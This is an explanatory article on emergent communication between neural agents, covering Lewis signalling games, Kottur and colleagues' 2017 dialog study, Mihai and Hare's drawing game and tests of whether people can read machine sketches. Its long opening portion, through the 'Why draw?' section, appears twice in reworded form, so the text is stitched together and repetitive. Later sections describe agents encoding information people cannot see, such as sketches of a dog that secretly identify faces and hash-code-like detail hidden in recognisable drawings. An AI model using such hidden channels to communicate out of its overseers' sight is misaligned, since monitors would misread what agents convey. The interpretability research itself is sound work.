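# Can messages that machines learn to send each other stay readable to people? Sketches, drawing budgets and interpretability weights

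## How agents learn to signal, and why outsiders cannot read the result

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies messages artificial agents develop themselves. Researchers give two or more agents, usually neural networks, a task that none of them can do alone, open a channel between them and reward them when they succeed together. Nobody tells the agents what any signal means. After enough rounds, they usually settle on a way of using the channel that gets the task done, but people usually cannot understand the messages. This is a problem for anyone who wants to work with the agents or check on them. Whether researchers can keep the messages readable, and how much task success they give up by doing so, depends a good deal on why the messages become unreadable.

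### Lewis's signalling game

The basic model comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) dealt with an old puzzle: words seem to have their meanings by agreement, but people would already have needed a language to agree on the first ones. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, explains his answer with the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church knows how the British troops are coming, but Revere, who has to place the defences, does not. The sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land and two if they come by sea. Two for land and one for sea would have worked equally well, as long as both men used the same code. If they use opposite codes, the defences go to the wrong place every time.

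The lanterns matter to the two men only because of what each expects of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and one that sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the general form of a signalling game. The state of the world is random. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not. Once a group of agents has settled on a mapping from things to messages and back, machine-learning researchers call that mapping a protocol.

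Researchers mostly study a variant called the referential game, in which the receiver must pick one thing out of several. Suppose they draw ten photographs from a large collection and make one of them, a boat, the target. The sender sees the boat and sends one symbol. The receiver sees the symbol and all ten photographs, in an order that doesn't reveal the target, and picks one. The nine wrong photographs are called distractors. The communication rate is the share of games in which the receiver picks the right candidate. It means little without the number of candidates, because a receiver that ignored the message would still pick the boat in 10% of games. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing with two photographs but is a strong result with a hundred.

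*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used the smallest version of the game, with two images, one symbol from a fixed vocabulary and Lewis's payoffs of 1 and 0. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) ran the game on tidy lists of attributes and on raw pixels.

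### Two networks, one loss

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers define a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. They calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss (the gradient), then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this many thousands of times.

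In a referential game, two networks, a sender and a receiver, share one loss, called the game loss. Training the receiver is routine. The sender is harder to train because it affects the loss only through its message, and symbols are discrete, so no gradient can pass through the choice between them. One solution is trial and error, in which the sender picks symbols partly at random and training makes those that preceded a success more probable and those that preceded a failure less probable. Another is to let the sender transmit a weighted mixture of symbols during training, so that the gradient can pass from the receiver's choice back to the sender's weights. The sender then has to send a single symbol only during testing.

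No person takes part in this procedure. The game loss depends only on which candidate was the target and which one this particular receiver favoured, so a message people can read and one that looks like static get the same loss if the receiver acts correctly on both. The loss therefore doesn't push training toward readable messages or away from them, and only a small share of the messages that would work are readable.

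### Six codes for three objects

How small a part shows up already with three objects (a dog, a boat and a chair) and three symbols. A perfect code gives each object a symbol of its own, and there are six ways to do that:

| Code | Dog | Boat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Each of the six codes wins every game if sender and receiver share it. Skyrms shows more generally that permuting the signals of any perfect code gives another perfect code, so meaning depends purely on where the players happened to settle. *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, a 2023 review, describes this settling as a broken symmetry, in which several codes are equally good and the signals mean something only after the players slide into one of them.

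Two pairs can train separately and then swap partners, so that the sender of one plays with the receiver of the other. If each pair was equally likely to learn any perfect code, the two codes match on all three objects in one case out of six, on exactly one object in three cases, and on none in two. The swapped pairs therefore succeed on an average of one object in three, which is no better than guessing. With ten objects and ten symbols there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and swapped pairs average 10%, again the same as guessing.

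This arithmetic is an idealisation, because real networks may not settle on every code with equal probability, but experiments suggest the same conclusion. In the baseline condition of *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), independently trained senders developed very different protocols, and agents communicated much less successfully with unfamiliar partners than with training partners. When the researchers added what they call an energy-based structure to the task, the senders' protocols became more alike and unfamiliar partners communicated better. Agents that have not trained together seem able to settle on the same code if something other than habit distinguishes the signals.

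In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) argue that agents trained together store one fixed protocol in their weights, when they would need the skill of working out a new protocol to communicate with a stranger. Their remedy applies the reshuffling argument to training. They scramble the symbols afresh in every episode, or tamper with some of the messages, and have a teacher agent show the symbol for every possible observation before the student agent has to use the code. Both methods improved play between strangers. A human partner, however, would have to learn a new code at the start of every game.

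A person observing two trained agents is in the same position as an agent trained separately from them. According to *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021), agents often fail to learn protocols that either of these outsiders can understand.

The players may also settle on a code that is less than perfect. In what Skyrms calls partial pooling, the sender uses one symbol for both boat and chair, and the receiver always answers it with "boat". They win two games in three if the objects are equally common, and neither can do better by changing alone. In his evolutionary model of the three-state game, a non-negligible share of starting points leads to partial pooling. Even an outsider with the full codebook could not then tell from the message whether the object was a boat or a chair, because the sender uses the same symbol for both.

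### What Kottur and colleagues found in 2017

Around 2016 and 2017, several groups reported that agents had developed human-interpretable language without human supervision. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examines when this happens. The agents' world had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The sender saw an object. The receiver did not, but it alone knew which two attributes to report, say colour and shape. So the receiver had to ask and the sender answer, over two rounds of one symbol each. Both agents earned a reward of 1 if the receiver got both attributes right and lost 10 otherwise. The researchers trained them by trial and error on 80% of the objects and kept the rest, about thirteen, for testing.

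They ran the game with three sets of restrictions. The figures show the share of games in which the receiver got both attributes right. Random guessing would give 6.25%.

| Receiver's symbols | Sender's symbols | Sender remembers round one | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the sender mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, sometimes several pairs. For example, both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 stood for the filled red triangle. Such a codebook has no entry for an object that never came up in training, which explains the 25.6%.

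The researchers then cut the vocabularies to what seemed the natural size, three symbols for three attributes and twelve for twelve attribute values. They expected this to end the cheating, but it did not. The receiver used its first question to name the task and wasted the second, while the meaning of the sender's second symbol depended on its first. Single symbols acquired steady meanings only when the sender had just four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. The receiver then used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style, and the symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to a question about colour.

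The first two columns of results matter most here. Every version reached 100% on familiar objects, so task success did not indicate which code a person could follow. This finding comes from a toy world of 64 objects and networks that are small by today's standards, and the verdict on readability rests on Kottur and colleagues' own inspection of the dialogues. Restricting the channel made the final code orderly enough for a person to learn from a short glossary, but did not tie its symbols to anything people already know. Without the glossary, nobody could guess that Y is a request for shape, and the agents would do just as well if X and Y traded places.

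### Why draw?

A drawing might supply the link. The same six codes are possible with pictures. A sender could draw a boat for the dog and a dog for the boat, and a receiver trained alongside it would understand just as well. But a newcomer who can see what the drawings look like would be misled. For strangers, the obvious code is the one in which each drawing looks like what it stands for. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and Lepore and Stone note that people facing a new coordination problem with strangers choose the same one far more often than they would by chance.

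Iconic signs work by resemblance, unlike conventional signs, which work only because their users have agreed on them. The distinction is not entirely clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Nelson Goodman among the philosophers who thought that pictures also represent things by convention. If Goodman was right, understanding a stick figure depends on learned habits of reading pictures. I doubt this weakens the case for drawing much, because nearly every human receiver already has those habits.

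## How agents learn to signal, and why outsiders cannot read the result

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies how artificial agents develop their own signals. Researchers give two or more agents, usually neural networks, a task that none of them can do alone, let them send each other messages, and reward them when they succeed together. Nobody tells the agents what any signal means. After enough rounds, the agents have usually found a way to use the messages to do the task, but people usually cannot understand them. This makes it harder to work with the agents or check on them. Whether researchers can keep the messages readable, and how much task success they lose by doing so, depends a good deal on why the messages become unreadable.

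### Lewis's signalling game

The basic model comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His book *Convention* (1969) addressed the old puzzle of how words can get their meanings by agreement, as they seem to, when people would already have needed a language to agree on the first ones. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain his approach with the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church knows how the British troops are coming, but Revere, who has to place the defences, does not. The sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land and two if they come by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it. If they used opposite codes, Revere would always put the defences in the wrong place.

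The lanterns matter to the two men only because of what each expects of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem, because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the general form of a signalling game. The sender sees a randomly chosen state of the world and sends a signal; the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not. Machine-learning researchers use "protocol" to mean the mapping from things to messages and back that a group of agents has settled on.

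Researchers mostly study a variant called the referential game, in which the receiver has to find one thing among several. Suppose they draw ten photographs from a large collection and make one of them, a boat, the target. The sender sees the boat and sends one symbol. The receiver sees the symbol and all ten photographs, in random order, and picks one. The nine wrong photographs are called distractors. A receiver that ignored the message would still pick the boat in 10% of games. The communication rate, the share of games in which the receiver picks the target, therefore has to be judged against the number of candidates. A rate of 50% is no better than chance with two photographs but is a strong result with a hundred.

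*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses the smallest version of the game, with two images, a one-symbol message from a fixed vocabulary, and a payoff of 1 or 0. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) uses both lists of attributes and raw pixels as input.

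### Two networks, one loss

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, researchers define a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. They calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss (the gradient), then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this many thousands of times.

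In a referential game, two networks share one loss, called the game loss. Training the receiver is routine. The sender is harder to train because it affects the loss only through its message, and the message is made of discrete symbols, which provide no gradient. One solution is trial and error. The sender picks symbols partly at random, and training makes each symbol more probable after a success and less probable after a failure. Another solution is to let the sender transmit a weighted mixture of symbols during training, so that the gradient can pass from the receiver's choice back to the sender's weights. The sender is then restricted to single symbols during testing.

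No person takes part in this procedure. The game loss depends on which candidate was the target and how this particular receiver rated the candidates. A message that people can read and one that looks like static therefore get the same loss if the receiver responds to both in the same way. The loss neither favors nor penalizes readable messages, which are a small fraction of the messages that would work.

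### Six codes for three objects

Three objects (a dog, a boat and a chair) and three symbols are enough to see this. A perfect code gives each object a symbol of its own, and there are six ways to do that:

| Code | Dog | Boat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Each of the six codes wins every game if sender and receiver share it. Skyrms makes the same point about his own three-signal example. Permuting the signals of a perfect code gives another perfect code, so a signal's meaning depends only on which code the players settle on. The review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) follows Skyrms in describing this as symmetry breaking. Several codes are equally good, and the signals mean nothing until the players settle on one.

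If two pairs are trained separately and each is equally likely to learn any code, the sender from one pair and the receiver from the other will on average do no better than guessing. With three objects, their codes match on all three in one case out of six, on exactly one in three cases, and on none in two, for an average of one object in three. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and the average is again the guessing rate, 10%.

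The arithmetic is an idealisation, since real networks may not arrive at every code with equal probability, but experiments point the same way. In the baseline condition of *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), independently trained senders developed very different protocols, and communication was much harder with unfamiliar partners than with training partners. Adding what the paper calls an energy-based structure made the senders' protocols more alike, which made communication with unseen partners easier. Agents that have not trained together can apparently arrive at the same code if something other than convention distinguishes the signals.

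Cope and Schoots (2021) argue in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* that joint training stores one fixed protocol in the agents' weights, whereas playing with a stranger requires the ability to work one out. They apply the reshuffling argument to training by scrambling the symbols in every episode or tampering with some of the messages. A "teacher" agent goes through all the possible observations with their symbols before the "student" has to use the code. Both methods improved play between strangers, but a human partner would have to learn a new code at the start of every game.

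A person observing two trained agents is in the same position as an agent that was trained separately from them. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) reports that agents often learn protocols that neither humans nor separately trained agents can understand.

The players may also settle on an imperfect code. In what Skyrms calls partial pooling, the sender uses one symbol for both boat and chair, and the receiver always answers it with "boat". They win two games in three if the objects are equally common, and neither player can do better by changing alone. In his evolutionary model of the three-state game, a non-negligible share of starting points leads to partial pooling. An outsider with the full codebook still could not tell from the message whether the sender meant a boat or a chair, because both get the same symbol.

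### What Kottur and colleagues found in 2017

By 2017 several groups had reported that agents developed human-interpretable language without human supervision. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) investigated when that happens. Their world had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The sender saw an object. The receiver did not, but only it knew which two attributes it had to report, such as colour and shape. The receiver therefore had to ask and the sender had to answer, over two rounds in which each agent sent one symbol. Both agents earned 1 point if the receiver got both attributes right and lost 10 otherwise. The researchers trained them by trial and error on 80% of the objects and kept the rest, about thirteen, for testing.

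They ran the game under increasingly tight restrictions. The percentages are the share of games in which the receiver got both attributes right. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Receiver's symbols | Sender's symbols | Sender remembers round one | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

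When each agent had 64 symbols, the sender mostly ignored the questions. It gave every object its own pair of symbols, and sometimes more than one pair. For example, both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 stood for the filled red triangle. Such a codebook has no entry for an object absent from training, which explains the 25.6%.

The researchers then cut the vocabularies to what seemed the natural size, three symbols for three attributes and twelve for twelve attribute values. To their surprise, the code was still very hard to interpret. The receiver named the task with its first question and conveyed nothing useful with its second, while the sender's second symbol had meaning only in combination with its first. Single symbols acquired steady meanings only when the sender had just four symbols and kept no memory between rounds. The receiver then used X to ask for colour, Y for shape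 and Z for style, and the sender's reply of 1 to a question about colour always meant blue.

Every version reached 100% on familiar objects, so success in training didn't show which code a person could follow. This result comes from a toy world and networks that are tiny by today's standards, and the judgment of readability rests on Kottur and colleagues' own inspection of the dialogues. Restricting the channel made the code more orderly but didn't connect it to anything people already know. A person could learn the final code from a short glossary, but without one nobody could guess that Y asks for shape, because the agents would do just as well if X and Y swapped meanings.

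### Why draw?

A drawing might supply that connection. The six codes are possible with pictures too, so a sender could draw a boat for the dog and a dog for the boat. A receiver trained alongside that sender would still choose correctly, but a newcomer who can see what the drawings look like would be misled. For strangers, the code that draws each object as itself is therefore the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and Lepore and Stone note that people facing a new coordination problem with strangers often settle on the same one, much more often than chance would predict.

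Iconic signs work by resemblance, while conventional signs work only because their users have agreed on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Nelson Goodman as a conventionalist even about pictorial representation. If Goodman was right, even a stick figure relies on shared habits of reading pictures. That would hardly weaken the case for drawing, since human receivers already have those habits and the agents would not have to negotiate anything new.

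In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) add a historical motive: people drew long before they wrote, and writing began with pictures. They built a referential game in which the only message is a sketch.

Mihai and Hare's sender starts with a photograph. VGG16, a vision network that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns it into a large set of visual features. Mihai and Hare freeze this network, keeping its weights fixed while the agents learn. This gives both agents some ability to interpret images from the start and prevents the features from becoming useful only for the game. A learned layer condenses the features to 64 numbers, and a small decoder network turns those into 80 coordinates, which give the horizontal and vertical positions of the start and end of each of 20 lines. The lines are straight, black and all the same width, on a white canvas as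 large as the photograph.

The receiver passes the sketch and every candidate photograph through the same frozen network and then through its own small learned network, which produces 64 numbers for each picture. To score a photograph, the receiver multiplies each of the sketch's numbers by the photograph's corresponding number and adds up the products. It picks the photograph with the highest score.

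### A pen that lets the gradient through

A renderer turns the 80 numbers, which are coordinates, into the pixels of the finished sketch. An ordinary renderer blackens the pixels that a line crosses and leaves the others white. Moving the end of a line slightly usually changes no pixels at all, and occasionally flips one abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which would stop training. Earlier researchers had got round this by trial and error, or by training a separate network to imitate a renderer. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching*, instead made the darkness of every pixel depend smoothly on its distance from the line.

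Take a pixel n and line number i, and let dᵢ(n) be the distance from the pixel to the nearest point of the line, which may be one of its ends. The ink that the line leaves on the pixel is

Rᵢ(n) = exp(−dᵢ(n)² / σ²)

On the line itself, the distance is zero and the ink is 1, which is full black. The ink falls quickly towards 0 further from the line. The constant σ² sets how quickly, and so determines both how thick the line looks and how far from it a pixel can still affect training. In the drawing game, σ² is 0.0005 on a canvas that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. For a picture 96 pixels wide, the ink is about 0.42 one pixel from the centre of the line, 0.03 at two pixels and practically 0 at three.

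The finished sketch S combines the 20 lines by inverting each one and multiplying:

S(n) = (1 − R₁(n)) × (1 − R₂(n)) × … × (1 − R₂₀(n))

Here 1 is white and 0 is black. A pixel far from every line is a product of numbers close to 1, so it stays white. A pixel on any line has a factor of 0, so it turns black regardless of the other 19 lines. Where two lines each leave ink of 0.42, the pixel's value is about 0.34, which is darker than the 0.58 that one line would give alone. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so the receiver cannot learn anything from the order of the lines.

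Because both formulas are smooth, a small shift in the end of a line changes the nearby pixels by a small and calculable amount. The formulas also blur the picture slightly, and they use a lot of memory when pictures are large or have many lines. Mihai and Hare consider neither a problem for simple sketches.

To compute the game loss, the researchers take 1 for each distractor, subtract the target's score and add the distractor's score. They count any negative result as zero, then add up the results. With a target score of 3, a distractor at 2.5 contributes 0.5 and a distractor at 1 contributes nothing. Training therefore pushes the target's score to at least 1 above every distractor's. The gradient of this sum runs back through the receiver, the pixels and the renderer to the 80 coordinates, and from there into the sender's weights.

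Mihai and Hare use three versions of the game. In the original, the receiver chooses among 100 photographs, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and several candidates may show the same kind of thing. In "OO-game same" (OO for object-oriented), every candidate belongs to a different class. Their main set of photographs has ten classes, so the receiver chooses among ten candidates and guessing succeeds 10% of the time. "OO-game different" keeps this rule, but the receiver's target is a different photograph of the same class as the one the sender saw. The sketch therefore has to convey "boat", and details specific to the sender's boat don't help.

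A sketch could look like its subject in any of these games, but the loss does not require it to. When trained on this loss alone, the agents communicated well through drawings that people could not decipher.

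## What it means for a machine's message to be readable, and how that is tested

Calling a drawing indecipherable is a claim about what people can't do with it. It might mean that nobody can say what the drawing shows, or that nobody could use it to find the right photograph. "Readable" covers at least four abilities, each with its own test.

| Sense | What a person can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Say what the drawing depicts | People name it, or rate how clearly it shows something |
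| Usable | Take the receiver's place and choose correctly | The human communication rate, compared with guessing |
| Faithful | Rely on the same features of the drawing as the machine receiver | Researchers remove or alter strokes and watch how both choices change |
| Learnable | Improve with practice | People play repeatedly and hear whether they were right |

Recognising a drawing as a boat doesn't help a person choose among ten candidates that are all boats. A drawing can also be usable without being recognisable. A person might see only a dark scribble along the bottom of the canvas, have no idea what it is, and still pick the one photograph with a dark foreground. That drawing would not be faithful if the machine receiver ignored the scribble and chose by the angle of a short line in the corner.

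Now suppose the person and the receiver both choose based on one long diagonal line. The person takes it for a ski slope and picks the mountain, but the receiver learned in training to pick the crane. Both would choose differently without the line, so they rely on the same feature, but the person is still wrong. Practice won't help the person much if the receiver's response to diagonals depends on everything else in the drawing. It would help with Kottur and colleagues' final code, which anyone could learn even though it can't be guessed.

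Which sense of "readable" matters depends on the purpose. Usable messages are enough for someone who only has to work with the agents, as are learnable ones if there is time to practise, but someone who wants to check on the agents needs faithful messages. Otherwise, that person may pick the same photograph as the receiver but be wrong about why the receiver chose it.

### Do the agents use the messages themselves?

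Before researchers could ask whether people understand the messages, they had to find out whether the agents were using them. By 2019 most papers showed that a communication channel raised the agents' reward, and many also described which messages tended to go with which situations. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that such descriptions can mislead.

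Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. They found signalling without listening in matrix games, where each agent picks an action and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Their agents sent symbols that indicated what the sender was about to do, but the symbols had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of the way the networks were built.

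Speaker consistency, a measure that other researchers had proposed, cannot detect this problem. For every action a and message m, it takes

p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

and adds up the results. Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then does a. If an agent takes each of two actions half the time and always announces them with different symbols, the sum is 1 bit. If the symbols have nothing to do with the actions, it is 0. The partner's behaviour doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent can score 1 bit with a partner that ignores every symbol.

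Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. In each state of the game, the researcher tries every possible message and calculates how the probability of each of the partner's actions changes. It is important to do this separately for each state because, if the payoffs change randomly from game to game, the best reply to a given message will be one action in some games and the other in the rest. An average over all games would then show no connection between message and reply, even though the partner relies on the message every time.

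In a referential game, the receiver can tell the target from the distractors only by the message, so a high communication rate already shows that it uses the message. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also accepts this. But a person who notices that the sketches resemble the photographs has found signalling, and the receiver may not use that resemblance to choose. Testing whether it does requires changing the drawing, which is why the faithfulness test in the table removes or alters strokes.

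Listening alone doesn't establish much either. Cope and Schoots call it "a relatively weak demand". A person whose choices depend on the drawing is listening in this sense, even if every choice is wrong.

### A dog that stands for a face

In an experiment by Mihai and Hare, what the drawing looks like has nothing to do with what it means. The agents played the original version of the drawing game with photographs of celebrities, so the receiver had to find the right face among 100. To make sketches readable, Mihai and Hare usually add a perceptual loss, which penalises differences between the sketch and the sender's photograph as a pretrained vision network represents them. This time they compared every sketch with the same picture of a dog:

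loss = game loss + λ × difference from the dog

The number λ sets how much the dog counts, and Mihai and Hare tried both full and partial constraints. The agents still communicated, but they succeeded less often than when the sketches had to resemble the faces. Mihai and Hare conclude that people would have no chance of working out which face the sender meant. This is their own judgment, since they report no test of these sketches with people, but it is hard to see how a viewer could identify a particular celebrity from a sketch of a dog.

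The trick is possible because the added term only penalizes departures from the dog. The sender still has 80 coordinates to set. If each could take two values, so close together that nobody would notice the difference, there would be 2⁸⁰ versions of the same dog, or about 10²⁴. That is far more than a sender needs to tell faces apart, although the receiver's vision network may not register every small shift.

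A viewer would correctly say that the drawing shows a dog, so it would get a high rating if researchers asked only whether it showed a recognisable object. But a person who took the receiver's place would do no better than guessing. In one respect this is worse than a sketch that looks like static, because a person looking at static knows that they haven't understood it.

Nobody would train agents this way for practical use, but the same method would work in a picture that shows its subject accurately. A sender could draw a boat that anyone recognises and use tiny shifts in the lines to indicate which boat it is.

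### What the class leaves unexplained

Something like this may happen in the ordinary drawing game. The receiver chooses among 100 photographs from ten classes, so about ten show the same kind of thing as the target. If it learned only "boat" from the sketch, it would have to guess among about ten boats and would be right about 10% of the time. In most versions trained with the perceptual loss, the agents succeed about 70% of the time. To match that rate by guessing among equally likely photographs, the receiver would have to narrow the choice to fewer than one and a half of them.

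So the sketch must convey much more than the class. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, ask whether the additional information is meaningful detail about the photograph, "some kind of neural hash code", or a mixture. A hash code is a short string that a program computes from a file. It identifies the file almost perfectly, but people can't tell what the file contains by reading the code.

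The argument from the class is inconclusive, because boats also differ in size, position and the direction they point. A sketch could show these differences in a form that people understand, and they might be enough to pick out one boat among ten. The 60 percentage points above the class-only rate are therefore an upper limit on what the hash code could contribute.

Mihai and Hare tested sketches trained on the perceptual loss with six human receivers, who each played 30 games. In each game, the person chose among ten photographs, some of which could belong to the same class. People picked a photograph of the right class in 100 of the 180 games, and in 69 of those 100 it was the right photograph. If the distractors are random, a person who recognised the class and then guessed within it would be right about 65% of the time, because the target is often the only photograph of its class. So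 people seem to have learned little from the sketches beyond the class. The machine receiver picked the right photograph in 93.3% of these games.

This comparison favours the hash code, but not decisively. It involves only 30 games, which may have had more or fewer same-class distractors than average. People may also have overlooked clues they could have understood, such as the position of the boat.

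A test of faithfulness would show more. Mihai and Hare suggest finding out which parts of a sketch, perhaps bundles of strokes, contribute to which aspects of its meaning, but leave this to later work. Researchers could start by deleting each of the 20 lines in turn, which is easy with this drawing method because leaving one factor out of the product removes one line. They could then record how the receiver's scores change and show the same altered sketches to people. The sketch is faithful if the lines that matter most to the receiver also matter most to people. If the receiver's answer changes when a line moves by a distance that nobody notices, the receiver is relying on something like a hash code.

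Such results would need careful interpretation. The receiver has never seen a sketch with 19 lines, so it might do badly only because the sketch is unfamiliar. Overlapping lines cause the opposite problem, since deleting one may change nothing while the other remains. It might be better to have a person copy the sketch by hand and give the receiver the copy, which would keep the features that people notice and lose the tiny shifts.

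### Chance, numbers and practice

Mihai and Hare reduced the number of candidates from 100 to ten for their human players, which raises the success rate of random guessing to 10%. The choice of distractors also affects how difficult the game is. A vague oval might be enough to find a face among nine lorries but not among nine other faces, although random guessing would succeed equally often in both games.

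A weakness of Mihai and Hare's study, which they call a pilot, is its small number of participants. Each group had six people, aged between 20 and 35, who each played 30 games in each of five settings, so each group played 180 games per setting. Even if those games were independent, a success rate near 40% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The sketches in each setting also came from one trained sender, although the researchers had trained ten for their other results. More participants would give a better estimate for that sender but wouldn't show whether other trained senders draw as clearly.

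The study's second group tested whether people can learn to read the sketches, which is rarely tested. These six people played the same games as the first group, but after each choice they were told whether they were right and which photograph was the target. With sketches trained on the game loss alone, the group with feedback succeeded in 13.9% of games, compared with 8.3% for the group without it. In the other settings, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

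Mihai and Hare report a probability below 0.0001 that the difference between 8.3% and 13.9% arose by chance. The counts don't support that much confidence. The percentages correspond to 15 and 25 successes in 180 games each, and a standard comparison of the two proportions gives a probability of about 0.09. People who guessed in every game would get 25 or more right about 6% of the time. The result is consistent with either slow learning or no learning.

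The design makes learning hard to detect because the reported rate averages all 30 games, including the first ones, before anyone has had time to learn. Comparing each person's early and late games would be more informative, and Mihai and Hare suspect that 30 games are too few. People who fail to learn a code by trial and error in 30 games might also find it easy to read with a glossary.

### Comparison with human drawings

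If people can name 20% of a machine's sketches, whether that is a poor result depends on how well they can name human sketches made under the same limits. In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) tested how well people could name human sketches drawn under time limits. They showed more than 5,000 people photographs of everyday objects from 128 categories and gave them 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw each one. Then 1,709 people, some of whom had also drawn, typed what they thought the sketches showed, choosing from a list of 1,854 labels. The test covered 8,192 sketches, with at least 12 judgments for each.

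Exact matches made up 3.1% of the labels for the four-second human sketches and 19.9% for the 32-second ones. Both figures are far above the guessing rate of about 0.05%, but they are low partly because of the scoring. People could offer up to five labels for a sketch, so a person who gave the right label and four others contributed one match in five. Near misses also counted as errors, and the wrong labels tended to be related to the right one, especially for the more detailed sketches.

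Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same test on 8,192 sketches by CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a set of curves until the sketch resembles a photograph according to CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIPasso was limited to 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes. People recognised its sketches about as often as human sketches made under the corresponding time limit. The labels they gave to the two kinds of sketch were similar when the sketches were detailed but differed when they were sparse. Sparse sketches by a person and a program may therefore be recognised equally often but mistaken for different things, which a success rate alone would not show. The comparison is flawed because limiting a person to four seconds is not equivalent to limiting a program to four strokes.

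*Sketchtopia* (Khan and Sarvadevabhatla, CVPR 2025) compares human and machine drawers in live games of Pictionary. One player has 120 seconds to draw a word, without writing, while the other types guesses. The drawer can respond to the guesses with icons such as a thumbs-up. The researchers recorded about 20,000 sessions between 916 players, and another 800 sessions in which one player was a program and the other didn't know it. Their drawing program, DrawBot, generates an image with a model fine-tuned on the players' sketches, then converts the image into strokes.

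Human guessers found the word in 51.6% of games with DrawBot, compared with 85.5% for human pairs on the test set. The gap was widest for words that don't name an object:

| Type of word | DrawBot as drawer | Human pairs, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 74% | 92.6% |
| Verbs | 56% | 84.2% |
| Adjectives | 30% | 79.1% |

Khan and Sarvadevabhatla explain that words like "hard" and "loud" don't correspond to a particular object, while most vision networks learn from pictures of objects. A referential game with photographs of boats and dogs would never expose a network's weakness with such words.

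Pictionary tests usability, and because the guesser can type anything, a lucky first guess is very unlikely. But the win rate also depends on how the drawer responds to wrong guesses, and DrawBot used the feedback icons quite differently from people. Because DrawBot learned from human drawings, its results don't show how well people would understand a protocol that agents had invented. The players were mostly young, right-handed English speakers from a limited region.

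A test from September 2026 shows that legibility remains a problem for much more capable systems. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) gave 14 multimodal language models, including GPT-6 Astra, a canvas with a starting shape and told them to turn it into the most original drawing they could. Twelve people rated each drawing without knowing which were by machines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the machine drawings averaged 0.45 for recognisability, compared with 0.53 for a sample of 300 human drawings. Only four of the 14 models beat the human average for recognisability. The machine drawings scored higher for creativity, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.41 for the human drawings.

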